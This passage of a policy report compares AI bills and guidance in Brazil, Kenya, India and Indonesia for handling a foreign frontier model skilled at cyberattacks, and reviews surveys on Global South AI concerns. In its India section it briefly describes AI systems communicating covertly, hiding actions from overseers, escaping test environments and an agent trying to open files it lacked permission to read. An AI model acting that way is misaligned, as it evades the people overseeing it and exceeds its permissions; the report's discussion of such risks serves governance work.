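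The emergency powers are faster because ANPD could use them before a case ends if it had good reason to fear harm that would be hard to repair. It could impose daily fines and perhaps suspend the model, although the text mentions only the fines. A developer that sells a lot in Brazil would probably respond within days. If it did not, ANPD would need help from courts and internet providers, as when the Supreme Court relied on providers to block X.

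Kenya's Commissioner could demand information on the first day and summon anyone within the country's jurisdiction, but the developer would have no premises there to inspect. The strongest option would be to class the model as an unacceptable risk, making it a crime to deploy or operate. Kenyan banks and hospitals would then stop using it, and the developer might lose a few customers, but a criminal group abroad would keep using it.

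| | Brazil's bill | Kenya's bill, from its digest |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer documents its tests but need not send them to ANPD | No duty on the developer of a general-purpose model |
| First demand for information | To the developer, once ANPD opens a case | To any AI provider, at once |
| Fastest way to restrict the model | Emergency measures against the developer | An enforcement notice, or classing the model as an unacceptable risk |
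| Maximum fine | R$50 million or 2% of revenue in Brazil | KSh5 million |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Yes, once regulators set the deadline and criteria | None mentioned |

If the model were open-weight, none of these measures could recall copies that people had already downloaded. Brazil's documentation duty would then be the most useful part of either bill, because the developer has to meet it before release.

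Existing law would help in both countries. Brazil's central bank already requires banks to have a cybersecurity policy and report serious incidents, and it could ask them on the first day how exposed they were. A Kenyan organisation that suffers a cyberattack must report it to the national cybercrime committee within 24 hours. These rules do not depend on an AI bill or a foreign developer's cooperation, but they do not give regulators the results of the developer's own tests.

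Adding a requirement to the Brazilian bill that developers send ANPD their test documents 30 days before release would help more than larger fines. It would raise W from zero to one month. Developers would already have the documents, so complying would take little extra work, though some would object to showing a foreign government the weaknesses of an unreleased model. ANPD would also need a secure way to warn the central bank and the operators of payment systems without telling attackers where to look.

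### Innovation

Companies and some researchers fear that the bills would burden local firms. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing Brazilian news site, named the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta among the Brazilian bill's opponents in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the law firm Campos Thomaz, describes the bill's definition of AI as broad enough to cover virtually any software. ITS Rio (2024), a technology policy institute, proposed reorganising an earlier draft around competitiveness, risk and innovation, with special attention to start-ups and to test environments where firms can try products under a regulator's supervision.

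Supporters can point out that the Senate's text met many of these concerns. It exempts most research before launch, provides for supervised test environments, and directs sector regulators to set separate criteria for small firms. Others worry that the Senate conceded too much. Zanatta and Rielli recount that Data Privacy Brasil publicly objected in 2024 to efforts to weaken the bill. In another article, Brasil de Fato blamed the committee's failure to vote on an earlier report by Gomes on lobbying by technology companies and the industry confederation, and on resistance from the right.

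The objection is stronger in Kenya. A fine of KSh5 million could put a Nairobi start-up out of business but would be negligible for OpenAI, so the penalties would hurt most the companies that pose the least frontier risk. The duties have the same flaw, because a three-person firm with a chatbot about maize would have to assess its effects on human rights and jobs. A revised bill could tie fines to revenue and reserve the strictest duties for developers of the most capable models.

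IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, made a related complaint about the July 2024 draft. It argued that the law should regulate uses of AI through general principles, since technical rules may quickly become obsolete. The bill addresses this by letting regulators update the high-risk list and requiring them to advise Congress on changes every four years. Four years is a long time in this field, so IAB's concern about detailed rules is reasonable. But a law that covered only uses would not address a dangerous capability until somebody had used it. Zanatta and Rielli also argue that a law of principles would be ineffective without specific rules for the gravest risks.

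### Copyright

Brazil's bill would make developers publish a summary of the protected works they used in training and pay the owners. Owners could also refuse to let developers use their works, except for non-commercial research by bodies such as universities, museums and libraries. Only owners who live in Brazil, or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent rights, would be paid.

Some senators wanted to remove the whole subject as too complex for a general AI law. Artists responded with a public campaign, and the singers Caetano Veloso and Milton Nascimento and the actor Fernanda Torres were among those who signed a letter to the senators. It is reasonable to ask companies that profit from a songwriter's work to pay for it, and if legislators postponed the question, they might never return to it.

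The copyright chapter has mixed effects on safety. It brought the bill public support that a chapter on test documents would never have attracted. It also raises the cost of complying, perhaps by far more than the safety duties do, which gives developers more reason to fight the whole bill or leave the market. Gomes's text does not specify whether the duty to pay applies to training abroad, where most frontier training takes place, so lawsuits seem likely. If the Chamber cannot agree on copyright, deputies could first pass the general-purpose tier as a short separate law. Artists would then lose their best chance of payment and stop supporting the tier.

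### Copying European law

Another objection is that the bills apply a European design to countries with different problems and smaller budgets. Kenya's four risk classes have the same names as the four levels commonly used to describe the EU's law. The EU can draw on regulators in 27 member states, whereas Kenya would start with one new office.

Brazil's bill copies less from the EU. It relies on existing sector regulators, has its own rules on paying artists and uses no computing threshold. Copying can help a small market, because a developer is more likely to reuse documents it has already written for the EU than to write new ones. Judging by the digest, the problem with Kenya's bill is that it copied the classes for particular uses, which mainly affect Kenyan deployers, but left out the tier for general-purpose models, which would let Kenya ask developers for documents they already have.

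In *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, Monyango defends the focus on deployers, arguing that institutions, not algorithms, must remain accountable for decisions such as hiring and lending. That is right when a bank wrongly refuses a loan, but deployer accountability does not help the bank when an outsider uses an AI model to attack it.

### Concentrated power

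Brazilian companies worried that one agency would gain too much power over AI in every industry. In 2024, the Senate dropped an early plan for a central authority and chose a system in which sector regulators keep their powers. Three senators still wanted to remove ANPD's authority over activities without a regulator. Gomes kept that authority and clarified that ANPD would act only where no other regulator does.

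The dispute continued in the lower house. Slides from September 2025, which the Câmara dos Deputados published, propose that members of the system elect a coordinator every two years and that sector agencies keep full control of their own fields. This would suit a bank that prefers to deal only with the central bank, but it would work badly for frontier models, which no sector agency covers, because each new coordinator would have to rebuild its technical team and its contacts with developers. Sector agencies could keep control of products while one permanent team handled the models those products are built on.

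Kenya's bill concentrates power more than Brazil's. A single office would classify systems, investigate complaints, impose fines and set up the process for appealing its own decisions. The Commissioner would also chair their own advisory committee. Parliament would have to approve the Commissioner's appointment, and the Commissioner could delegate powers to existing regulators, but it would still be sensible to add an appeals body outside the office.

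The Commissioner might also lack enough independence from the government. The president could remove the Commissioner for incompetence or misconduct on a minister's recommendation, and the office could accept gifts and donations. A Commissioner who criticised a foreign developer while the government was trying to attract its data centre might need more protection than the bill provides.

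## Guidelines in India and a presidential regulation in Indonesia

Neither India nor Indonesia has a general AI law. India's government published guidelines in November 2025 that are mostly voluntary for companies. Indonesia's government has drafted two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national roadmap, but was still working on both at the end of October 2026. Both governments have put off a statute, partly because they want to understand the technology better first.

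### How guidance and executive rules work

A government that takes this approach starts by asking companies to follow principles, such as fairness or human oversight, and relies on existing laws for enforcement. A fraudster who clones a company director's voice is still committing fraud, so the police do not need an AI law to make an arrest. Parliament passes a new law only if existing laws leave a gap.

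Governments can issue guidance quickly and drop it just as quickly. On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry advised online platforms to get the government's permission before offering Indians AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-ups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry issued a new advisory that asked for labels instead of permission. For those two weeks, India had something close to pre-release approval on paper, though courts were unlikely to enforce it.

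Ministers can also issue binding rules if an existing statute gives them the power. India's government used the Information Technology Act of 2000 to make rules on AI-generated content. It published a draft in October 2025, and the rules took effect four months later. Brazil's AI bill, by comparison, has been in Congress since 2023. But ministers can only make rules that the statute authorizes. Indonesia's presidential regulations are similarly limited, because they bind ministries but rank below statutes, and under Indonesian law only a statute or a regional regulation can create a crime.

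### India's seven principles

A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee, which the IT ministry set up in July 2025, worked from an earlier draft that had received more than 2,500 comments.

India's guidelines take their principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India and adapt them for every sector. The seven principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

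"Innovation over restraint" is the principle most likely to affect a decision about a frontier model. The committee explains that responsible innovation should have priority over "cautionary restraint", all other things being equal. Other things are seldom equal for a model that finds software flaws, because it helps both the bank that repairs them and the criminal who exploits them. The principle doesn't determine which effect matters more, but it makes innovation the default, so an official who wants to delay a product has to justify the delay.

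India's general approach is to govern uses of AI through each sector's regulators, "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself". The committee concluded that, given the risks it saw in 2025, "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed".

An annex matches harms to existing laws. The criminal code covers impersonation with deepfakes, for example, and consumer law covers misleading advertisements for AI products. The committee also looked for gaps. Indian law bans using medical scans to find out a foetus's sex, because some parents would abort girls. The committee wants that law reviewed now that AI models can analyse the scans. A short amendment could close this gap faster than a general AI law. However, the annex has no entry for a model that helps criminals break into computers. The criminals would be violating the Information Technology Act, but the developer probably would not.

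### Voluntary measures

The committee wants companies to adopt codes of practice, follow technical standards and publish reports on the risks their AI systems pose in India. Companies could share sensitive parts of these reports with regulators in confidence. An honest report from a frontier developer would be very useful to CERT-In, especially if the agency received it before the model was released.

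In return, companies might get official certification, technical help, access to supervised test environments and a better chance of raising venture capital. These rewards would appeal to an Indian start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not need Indian venture capital or a government toolkit, so the incentives are weakest for the companies whose models pose the most frontier risk. The committee also counts on competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings to pressure companies that break their promises.

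Some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures. The committee suggested that the ministry could publish a compliance schedule, with a period of nine to twelve months that would have ended in November 2026.

The committee advises regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" and to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary. An office with few staff has good reason to work this way. But a new model's dangerous capabilities have not harmed anyone when it is released, so a regulator who followed the advice closely would often act too late. The committee offsets this a little by recommending simulation exercises and research into future risks.

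### Frontier models and loss of control

The guidelines have no separate tier for frontier models, and no duty depends on a model's capabilities or training compute. The closest term, "foundation models", appears mainly in the glossary and in passages about India's own AI industry.

The committee gives more attention to loss of control, one of six kinds of risk on its list. The others are malicious use, bias, failures of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. The committee warns that advanced AI systems might communicate through covert protocols and cooperate in ways that people cannot stop. It recommends that people be able to review or override AI systems at critical decision points. For systems that act too fast for that, as in algorithmic trading, the committee suggests automatic circuit breakers. It also recommends regular testing and audit trails in critical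 sectors.

An Indian power company could adopt all of this without a developer's help. Requiring an AI agent to ask an engineer before it switches off a substation, for example, protects the grid whichever model the agent runs on. But the company would have trouble testing whether the model tends to hide its actions from the people overseeing it. The developer is much better placed to run such tests, and the committee does not ask developers to do so.

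The committee's language on this subject is unusually firm. It wants the government to "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, and the government's own summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), even uses the word "mandating". Neither document identifies the law that would make oversight compulsory.

### The incident database

The committee proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would draw on smaller databases that sector regulators would keep in a common format. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report incidents, and companies could do so in confidence and without fear of penalties. This might persuade a bank to report a loss it would otherwise hide. A classified part of the database would cover cyberattacks and disinformation.

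The guidelines define an AI incident in two ways. The main text uses the OECD's definition, which requires that the AI system lead to harm. The glossary also includes malfunctions and unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If an AI agent in a hospital tried and failed to open patient files that it had no permission to read, this would be an incident only under the glossary's definition. That definition is better for anticipating risks because other hospitals can learn from near misses before a patient is hurt.

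The action plan schedules preparatory work on the database for the short term and its operation for the medium term, but gives no dates for either.

### Which bodies and rules were in place by late 2026

Two new bodies are supposed to coordinate this work. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, would bring together ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief it on new AI capabilities and gaps in the law. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau still listed both as recommendations. India's safety institute had funded projects, but in October a senior official was still waiting for it to be formally constituted. Older bodies, chiefly CERT-In and the Reserve Bank, therefore did most of the known work on frontier models in 2026.

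India's main binding rules on AI cover synthetic content. Since 20 February 2026, online platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. They must also remove unlawful material within three hours of an order from a court or the government, down from 36 hours. These rules help victims of deepfakes but do not address what a model can do in a cyberattack.

The way India enforces these rules also makes them hard to extend to developers. A platform that breaks them can lose its legal immunity for what users post. But the committee notes that many AI systems that generate content do not seem to qualify for this immunity, so the threat of losing it does not affect their developers. It recommends amending the Information Technology Act to define developers and deployers and set out what each must do. Depending on the duties parliament includes, the amendment could give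 India more influence over foreign developers than all of the voluntary measures together.

CERT-In's 2022 directions, issued under the same act, are also binding. They require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep computer logs for 180 days.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed India's plans

India's government took frontier models much more seriously after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but neither CERT-In's preparations nor the plans for domestic computing power placed a new legal duty on developers. The year's events seem to have changed what the government tests and builds more than its laws.

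The committee concluded that India needs no AI law given the risks in 2025, but its long-term plan includes new laws for new risks and capabilities. It finished its work about five months before the Mythos announcement. Ravindran has since called for tiered rules on who may use powerful AI systems, which go further than the voluntary measures his committee proposed. However, a former chair's opinion is weak evidence of what the ministry will do.

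### Indonesia's draft on AI ethics

The ethics draft is dated 27 January 2026. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, it covers AI developers, data providers, companies that supply or operate AI systems, businesses in particular sectors, the government and users. The term "developer" could include foreign developers, but the analysis mentions no clause on companies abroad and no duty to appoint a representative in Indonesia.

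| Class of risk | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Uses that threaten users' safety and human rights | Live face recognition in public places without a legal basis; scoring citizens to decide which services they get |
| High | AI that uses sensitive personal data or may significantly affect rights, safety or essential services | Systems that use health or biometric data |
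| Low | AI that poses little or no threat to rights or public safety | A chatbot that gives an office's opening hours; shopping recommendations |

Like the classes in Brazil's and Kenya's bills, these are hard to apply to frontier models because one model can power both the chatbot and a system that reads medical records. The definition of unacceptable risk also fits cyberattacks badly, because it refers to the safety of users, while a model that writes malware endangers other people. A regulator could more easily classify such a model as high-risk because it may affect public safety or essential services.

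Companies would assess their own systems for bias, privacy and social risks. The responsible ministry could pass complaints about a system to the company for follow-up. Ministries would report regularly on their sectors, and the communications ministry would run a monitoring system whose technical requirements are still to come. Mondaq's analysis advises businesses to adopt human oversight, audit trails and plans for handling incidents, but does not quote the draft as requiring them.

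The draft has no full system of licences or sanctions. A company that ignored a complaint could face penalties under another law, such as the one on personal data, but only if it had broken that law. Ministries and businesses would have two years to prepare, more than three times as long as open-weight models take to match closed ones at cyber tasks. Models that anyone can download could therefore match the hacking skills of several closed models before the preparations were complete.

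Defence and national security are exempt, as are non-commercial testing, development and research.

### Indonesia's draft roadmap

The other draft regulation is a plan for 2026 to 2029, mostly about how Indonesia will use and pay for AI. *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) describes it as a roadmap for ministries and regional governments to adopt AI, especially in the president's priority programmes, which include a $15 billion free meals scheme.

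Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of an Indonesian law firm, explain that a task force led by the communications minister would monitor progress and keep ministries from issuing overlapping rules. A "Sovereign AI Fund" would help finance the industry, and investors in strategic projects would have to include plans for developing local talent. Early projects include predicting food prices and screening for tuberculosis.

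The task force's job of aligning technical standards across government is probably the most useful part for frontier risk. If the task force required every ministry to test a model in Indonesian before buying it, developers that wanted those contracts would have to take part. Nothing in Fitrianggraeni and Putri's summary suggests that the task force plans such a requirement. The requirement would also be less effective if the same minister were also under pressure to get AI into school kitchens quickly.

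### A year of drafting

Officials had hoped to finish the regulations in 2025. In June 2026 the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, was still stressing the urgency of AI-specific rules (Antara News, *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia*, 2026). The government was still preparing both regulations on 17 July (CNN Indonesia, *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI*, 2026) and on 20 October (Wicaksono, *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional*, 2026).

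Ten days later, the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, explained the slow pace. "We need to map out these developments comprehensively first," he said, so that regulation would not become too burdensome. Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) also quotes his warning that an error by AI agents with the authority to act in banking could have "fatal consequences", and he thought it might even cause wider economic chaos. He said Indonesia relies for now on its laws on electronic transactions and personal data.

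President Prabowo Subianto shares at least part of this concern. In November he told a summit of Southeast Asian leaders and Japan that AI must stay under human control (Putra, 2026, *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*). Yet by 5 December there was no public indication that he had signed either regulation. If he signs the roadmap in January 2027, a quarter of the period it covers will have passed.

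Indonesia's president can issue a regulation without a vote in parliament, but the ministries still have to agree on the text, and there is no deadline for finishing it. Using a presidential regulation has therefore saved Indonesia little time.

### A law after the regulations

Some Indonesians doubt that presidential regulations are enough. The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) calls relying only on executive orders and decrees "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology.

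On 17 November, the parliamentary commission that oversees communications proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, parliament's list of bills to work on that year. Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, reports that Bob Hasan, chair of the legislation body, said the bill can go on the short-term list only if it has an academic draft, the background study that normally accompanies an Indonesian bill. Without one, it must wait for the medium-term list. Even a place on the 2027 list would not guarantee a vote that year.

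Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of the commission, argued that Indonesia had fallen behind neighbours such as Malaysia and Singapore, which he said already had detailed rules. He was partly wrong about Singapore, whose approach the Indian committee describes as voluntary. Singapore is ahead of Indonesia more in testing than in legislation.

The commission is also still working on a cybersecurity and resilience bill. That bill may matter more than an AI law for attacks that use frontier models, because it could set duties for the organisations that criminals attack.

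### A new model that is much better at cyberattacks

The scenario used to test the Brazilian and Kenyan bills also works for India's guidelines and Indonesia's presidential regulation. In it, a foreign developer with no local office releases a model far better than earlier ones at breaking into corporate networks.

Before the release, neither government could demand anything specifically about the model's hacking skills. India's committee would like the developer to share a risk report, but the developer may decline. Under Indonesia's ethics draft, if it were in force, the developer would be expected to assess itself. Banks would get no advance warning unless the developer chose to give it.

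After the release, India could act faster than Brazil or Kenya in some respects. The Information Technology Act lets CERT-In demand information from companies and give them instructions on the first day. Its six-hour reporting rule would also speed up warnings, since Kenya allows 24 hours. If a bank in Surat noticed at nine in the morning that criminals had broken into its systems, it would have to tell CERT-In by three in the afternoon, and CERT-In could warn other banks that evening. But the directions don't require the model's developer to report, because the attack was on the bank. This is true even if the developer's own monitoring shows that criminals are using the model against Indian companies.

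If the developer ignored CERT-In's questions, India could block its app and website, as it did with TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, citing national security. This is a serious threat to a company with as many Indian users as OpenAI. However, blocking a major developer would also cut off many Indian businesses and possibly CERT-In's own defensive tools.

Indonesia's ministry could block the model too, as it did with Grok, but its options short of a block are weaker. Its response to a worldwide wave of cyberattacks that used AI agents in November 2026 gave some idea of how it would respond to the model. Nezar said the ministry was waiting for advice from the national cyber agency, BSSN (Almira, 2026, *Komdigi dan BSSN Siapkan Langkah Atasi Lonjakan Serangan Siber*). BSSN was running simulations to strengthen Indonesia's digital infrastructure, and the ministry urged public bodies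 to be more vigilant.

A communications ministry can reasonably defer to a cyber agency. But the ministry has the power to block a service, while BSSN has the technical knowledge to decide whether a block would help, so they need to agree on a procedure before the next attack. Two days later, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing rules against attacks by AI agents. These would be in addition to two AI regulations the government had not yet finished.

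| | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A risk report, if the developer volunteers one | Nothing now; a self-assessment under the ethics draft |
| First demand for information | CERT-In can ask companies at once | The ministry can ask, with the threat of a block behind it |
| Fastest way to restrict a closed model | Blocking the app and website | Blocking the app and website |
| Who must report an attack | The victim, within six hours | The victim, within 72 hours if personal data leaked |
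| New penalties for the developer | None in the guidelines | None in the ethics draft, according to Mondaq |

Blocking would do little against an open-weight model, and it would not stop a criminal abroad from using a closed model against an Indonesian bank. As in Brazil, the central bank would probably be the most useful authority in the first week.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that AI rules become outdated quickly. If India had passed an AI law in November 2025, its drafters would not have known about Mythos, export orders that determine foreign access, or agents getting outside their test environments. They might well have focused the law on deepfakes, on which the committee had called for immediate action. A ministry can correct guidelines within weeks, while a parliament may take years to amend a law.

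Scarce staff are another reason. The Indian committee mentions limited regulatory capacity and the lack of a lead regulator for emerging technology. A law that required developers to submit test results would accomplish little if neither government had staff who could evaluate them. Brazil's experience also suggests that legislation is a slow way to get binding rules, since penalties under its bill are unlikely before 2029. India's rules on synthetic content are narrower than Brazil's bill but already in force.

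A voluntary code, however, gives a government almost no leverage over a foreign developer. It carries no fine and does not threaten the developer's access to the market, so the developer loses almost nothing by refusing. The developer will follow the code if doing so is cheap or good for its reputation, and can stop if that changes.

Waiting is also less risky with domestic companies than with foreign ones. If Sarvam AI, an Indian model builder, turned out to have a dangerous model, the government could send inspectors the same week. It cannot send them to a laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing, so it needs the right to information before an emergency.

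A statute would not automatically give a regulator the right to see developers' test documents before release. Brazil's bill, for example, does not require developers to submit them. An executive rule can also bind foreign companies if the government can credibly threaten to enforce it. In July 2022 Indonesia blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam because they had not registered under a 2020 ministerial regulation. They registered, and the ministry restored access. This required no new act of parliament, but registering costs a company far less than changing a model.

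These arguments support a narrow binding duty, with guidance for everything else. Developers could be required to give CERT-In or BSSN, on the day a model becomes available in the country, whatever safety documents they have already prepared for European or Californian authorities. Such a rule would go out of date slowly, because it refers to documents rather than to particular capabilities or amounts of computing power. A team of five could read the documents. India could include the duty when it amends the Information Technology Act. Indonesia might add it to the conditions for registration, though it would first have to check that it was compatible with its trade agreement with the United States.

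India's market is large enough that most developers would probably comply. Indonesia's leverage is less certain because AI use there is still modest. A developer might still hand over the documents, since it has already written them and Indonesia has shown it is willing to block a service.

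## Whether safety concerns in the Global South differ

Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya have all put more work into deepfakes, personal data and local industry than into what frontier models might be able to do. People often explain this by saying that the Global South sees AI risk differently. That could mean that the public there has different worries from the public in rich countries, that governments rank the same risks differently, or that the risks do more damage there. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, Kenyans could have the same worries as Germans and still lose far more when a payment system fails.

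*Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) lists the digital divide as a concern of Africa and existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out or permanently cripple humanity, as a concern of Western nations. Its table covers both public perception and governance, so a reader cannot tell whether Africans, their governments or the researchers who study them are concerned about the digital divide.

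### What people worry about

The best test of the claim about the public is a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports results from 25 countries, including all four. Between January and April 2025, interviewers questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States, face to face in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya and by phone in Europe. In June, 5,023 Americans also answered. The survey asked how the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel.

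| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% | 9% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 10% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 2% | 8% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% | 43% |
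| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% | 49% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 4% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 35% |

In these figures, people in rich countries are not consistently more or less worried than people in poor ones. Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, while Indonesians and Kenyans fell between the Germans and the French. India stands out partly because a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Among those who answered, 19 out of 74, or 26%, were mainly concerned, which is close to the German figure.

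Many respondents knew very little about AI. Almost half of Kenyan adults had heard nothing about it, yet only 10% gave no answer, so at least 39% gave an opinion on something the interviewer had just described to them. The description mentioned recognising speech and pictures, so someone who first learned of AI from it is unlikely to have been thinking about malware or pathogens.

Pew's question also measures how worried people are, not what worries them. Public First, a British research firm, came closer to measuring what worries people in a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia but not Kenya. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the most common fears included losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The article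 does not break these fears down by country, so it does not show whether Indonesians fear loss of control as much as Canadians do, but it gives no evidence that this fear is limited to rich countries.

Countries seem to differ more in their hopes for AI than in their fears. In the same poll, Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, and Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazil's optimism contrasts with its result in the Pew survey, but the two polls asked different questions, and a Brazilian can be uneasy about AI in daily life while expecting it to help the country overall. A 2026 survey of young people in ten countries, including India and Kenya, found that nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to Stuff.

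People can expect benefits from AI and still worry about their jobs. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that two-thirds of online adults in India thought AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States. An Ipsos survey covered in Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* found that nearly all respondents in India and Kenya worried about how companies and others handle their data.

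People in the four countries differ most in how much they trust their governments to regulate AI. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate it effectively, compared with 74% of Indonesians, 54% of Kenyans and 36% of Brazilians. Among Americans, 44% did. About six in ten Kenyans trusted the United States to regulate AI, and about as many trusted China. Only about a third of Brazilians trusted either. A Kenyan ministry could therefore probably cite an American or Chinese evaluation without much public suspicion, while a Brazilian ministry would have to do more to justify citing one.

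### The New Delhi summit

Governments set out their priorities most visibly at a series of international AI summits. India hosted the fourth in February 2026, the first to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its theme was "AI for All". *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai) contrasts the summit's emphasis on farming, healthcare, education and public services with rich countries' attention to frontier capabilities.

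The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, including access to AI resources, skills, science and economic growth. Its passage on security calls for "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. "Voluntary" appears ten times, while "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear. Rai's summary credits the declaration with commitments to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which is more than the text supports.

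The text gives just as little attention to present harms. It does not mention deepfakes, biased hiring software or surveillance, and its only response to job losses is retraining. It is therefore poor evidence that developing countries care about present harms instead of catastrophe. It is better evidence that a host seeking investment prefers to talk about benefits. Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, announced $110 billion in AI infrastructure spending at the summit.

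The declaration also does not show that countries in the Global South rank risks differently, because the United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union endorsed it alongside Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya. An early list has 87 countries and two organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91 endorsers. The same four southern countries accepted this text about development when India was the host, but they had also signed the declaration of the first summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023 and which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

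The AI summits began to turn away from catastrophic risk in a rich country, before New Delhi. In February 2025, France broadened the agenda at the Paris summit with a declaration on open and inclusive AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) instead groups Paris with the earlier summits in Britain and Seoul as emphasising frontier risks and safety commitments, a description that fits those two better than Paris.

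### How African governments rank the risks

National strategies are a better guide to a government's concerns than a text that dozens of governments negotiated. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reviews 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. It rates every strategy's emphasis on development as high. The emphasis on safety is rated low for six of the thirteen countries and medium to high for Kenya.

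Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weaker democratic oversight and AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Governments mostly discussed the proximate risks and largely ignored the structural ones. One reason is that officials have no obvious first step to take against a future system that escapes human control. A doctored video, by contrast, has a victim, possibly a minister, and an existing regulator can deal with it.

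The finding depends somewhat on how Iluobe and Selvan sorted the risks. Kenya's strategy identifies "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems. Both seem to be about concentrated power, but the researchers present them as examples of attention to proximate risk. Kenya's government may therefore think about structural risk more than the paper suggests, though mostly as dependence on foreign companies. The documents also show only what governments chose to publish, and the sample excludes statements in which AI was not the main subject.

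Other evidence supports this. *AI and the Global South* (2026), by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, concentrates on digital transformation, jobs and industry. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI." *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that found any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Only Kenya had a government framework, government action and activity by groups outside government.

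Putting development first does not clearly set these governments apart. American and European leaders also promise growth from AI, and Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that Africa is not unique in putting adoption before governance. Rich governments can more easily promote adoption and govern AI at the same time, because they do not have to split a small pool of engineers between a safety institute and the ministry that tries to attract data centres.

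### Where the same failure does more damage

Shared digital systems are probably the clearest source of extra exposure. Rai reports that policymakers at the New Delhi summit wanted AI to work within India's national identity, payment and data platforms. India's central bank has warned of the danger when many institutions share a weakness. A trader in Nairobi who takes payments, pays suppliers and keeps savings through M-Pesa may have to close for the day if it fails, whereas a shopper in Berlin whose banking app fails can usually pay with cash or another card. One advantage of concentration is that a single operator can repair a flaw for everyone at once, while thousands of American banks must each install their own update.

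Poorer countries may also be slower to repair software, since they have fewer engineers, but the evidence is thin. Segun and colleagues mention government websites with weak security but don't report how long repairs take. Rich countries can be slow too. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier.

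The evidence on fraud is more concrete but mostly anecdotal. Segun and colleagues describe criminals in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. They also cite a count of 840 million "cyber threats" in Kenya in the last three months of 2024. Such counts can include harmless scans and failed attacks, so they are a poor measure of financial losses.

Claims about elections need even more caution. Segun and colleagues report that altered audio and automated accounts worsened ethnic tension around Kenya's August 2022 election. That was three months before ChatGPT's release, so today's frontier models were not involved. OpenAI later banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election, which shows an attempt to influence voters but not that it worked. Even so, a forged recording could do more harm in a country where an election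 dispute might turn violent than in one where the courts would settle it.

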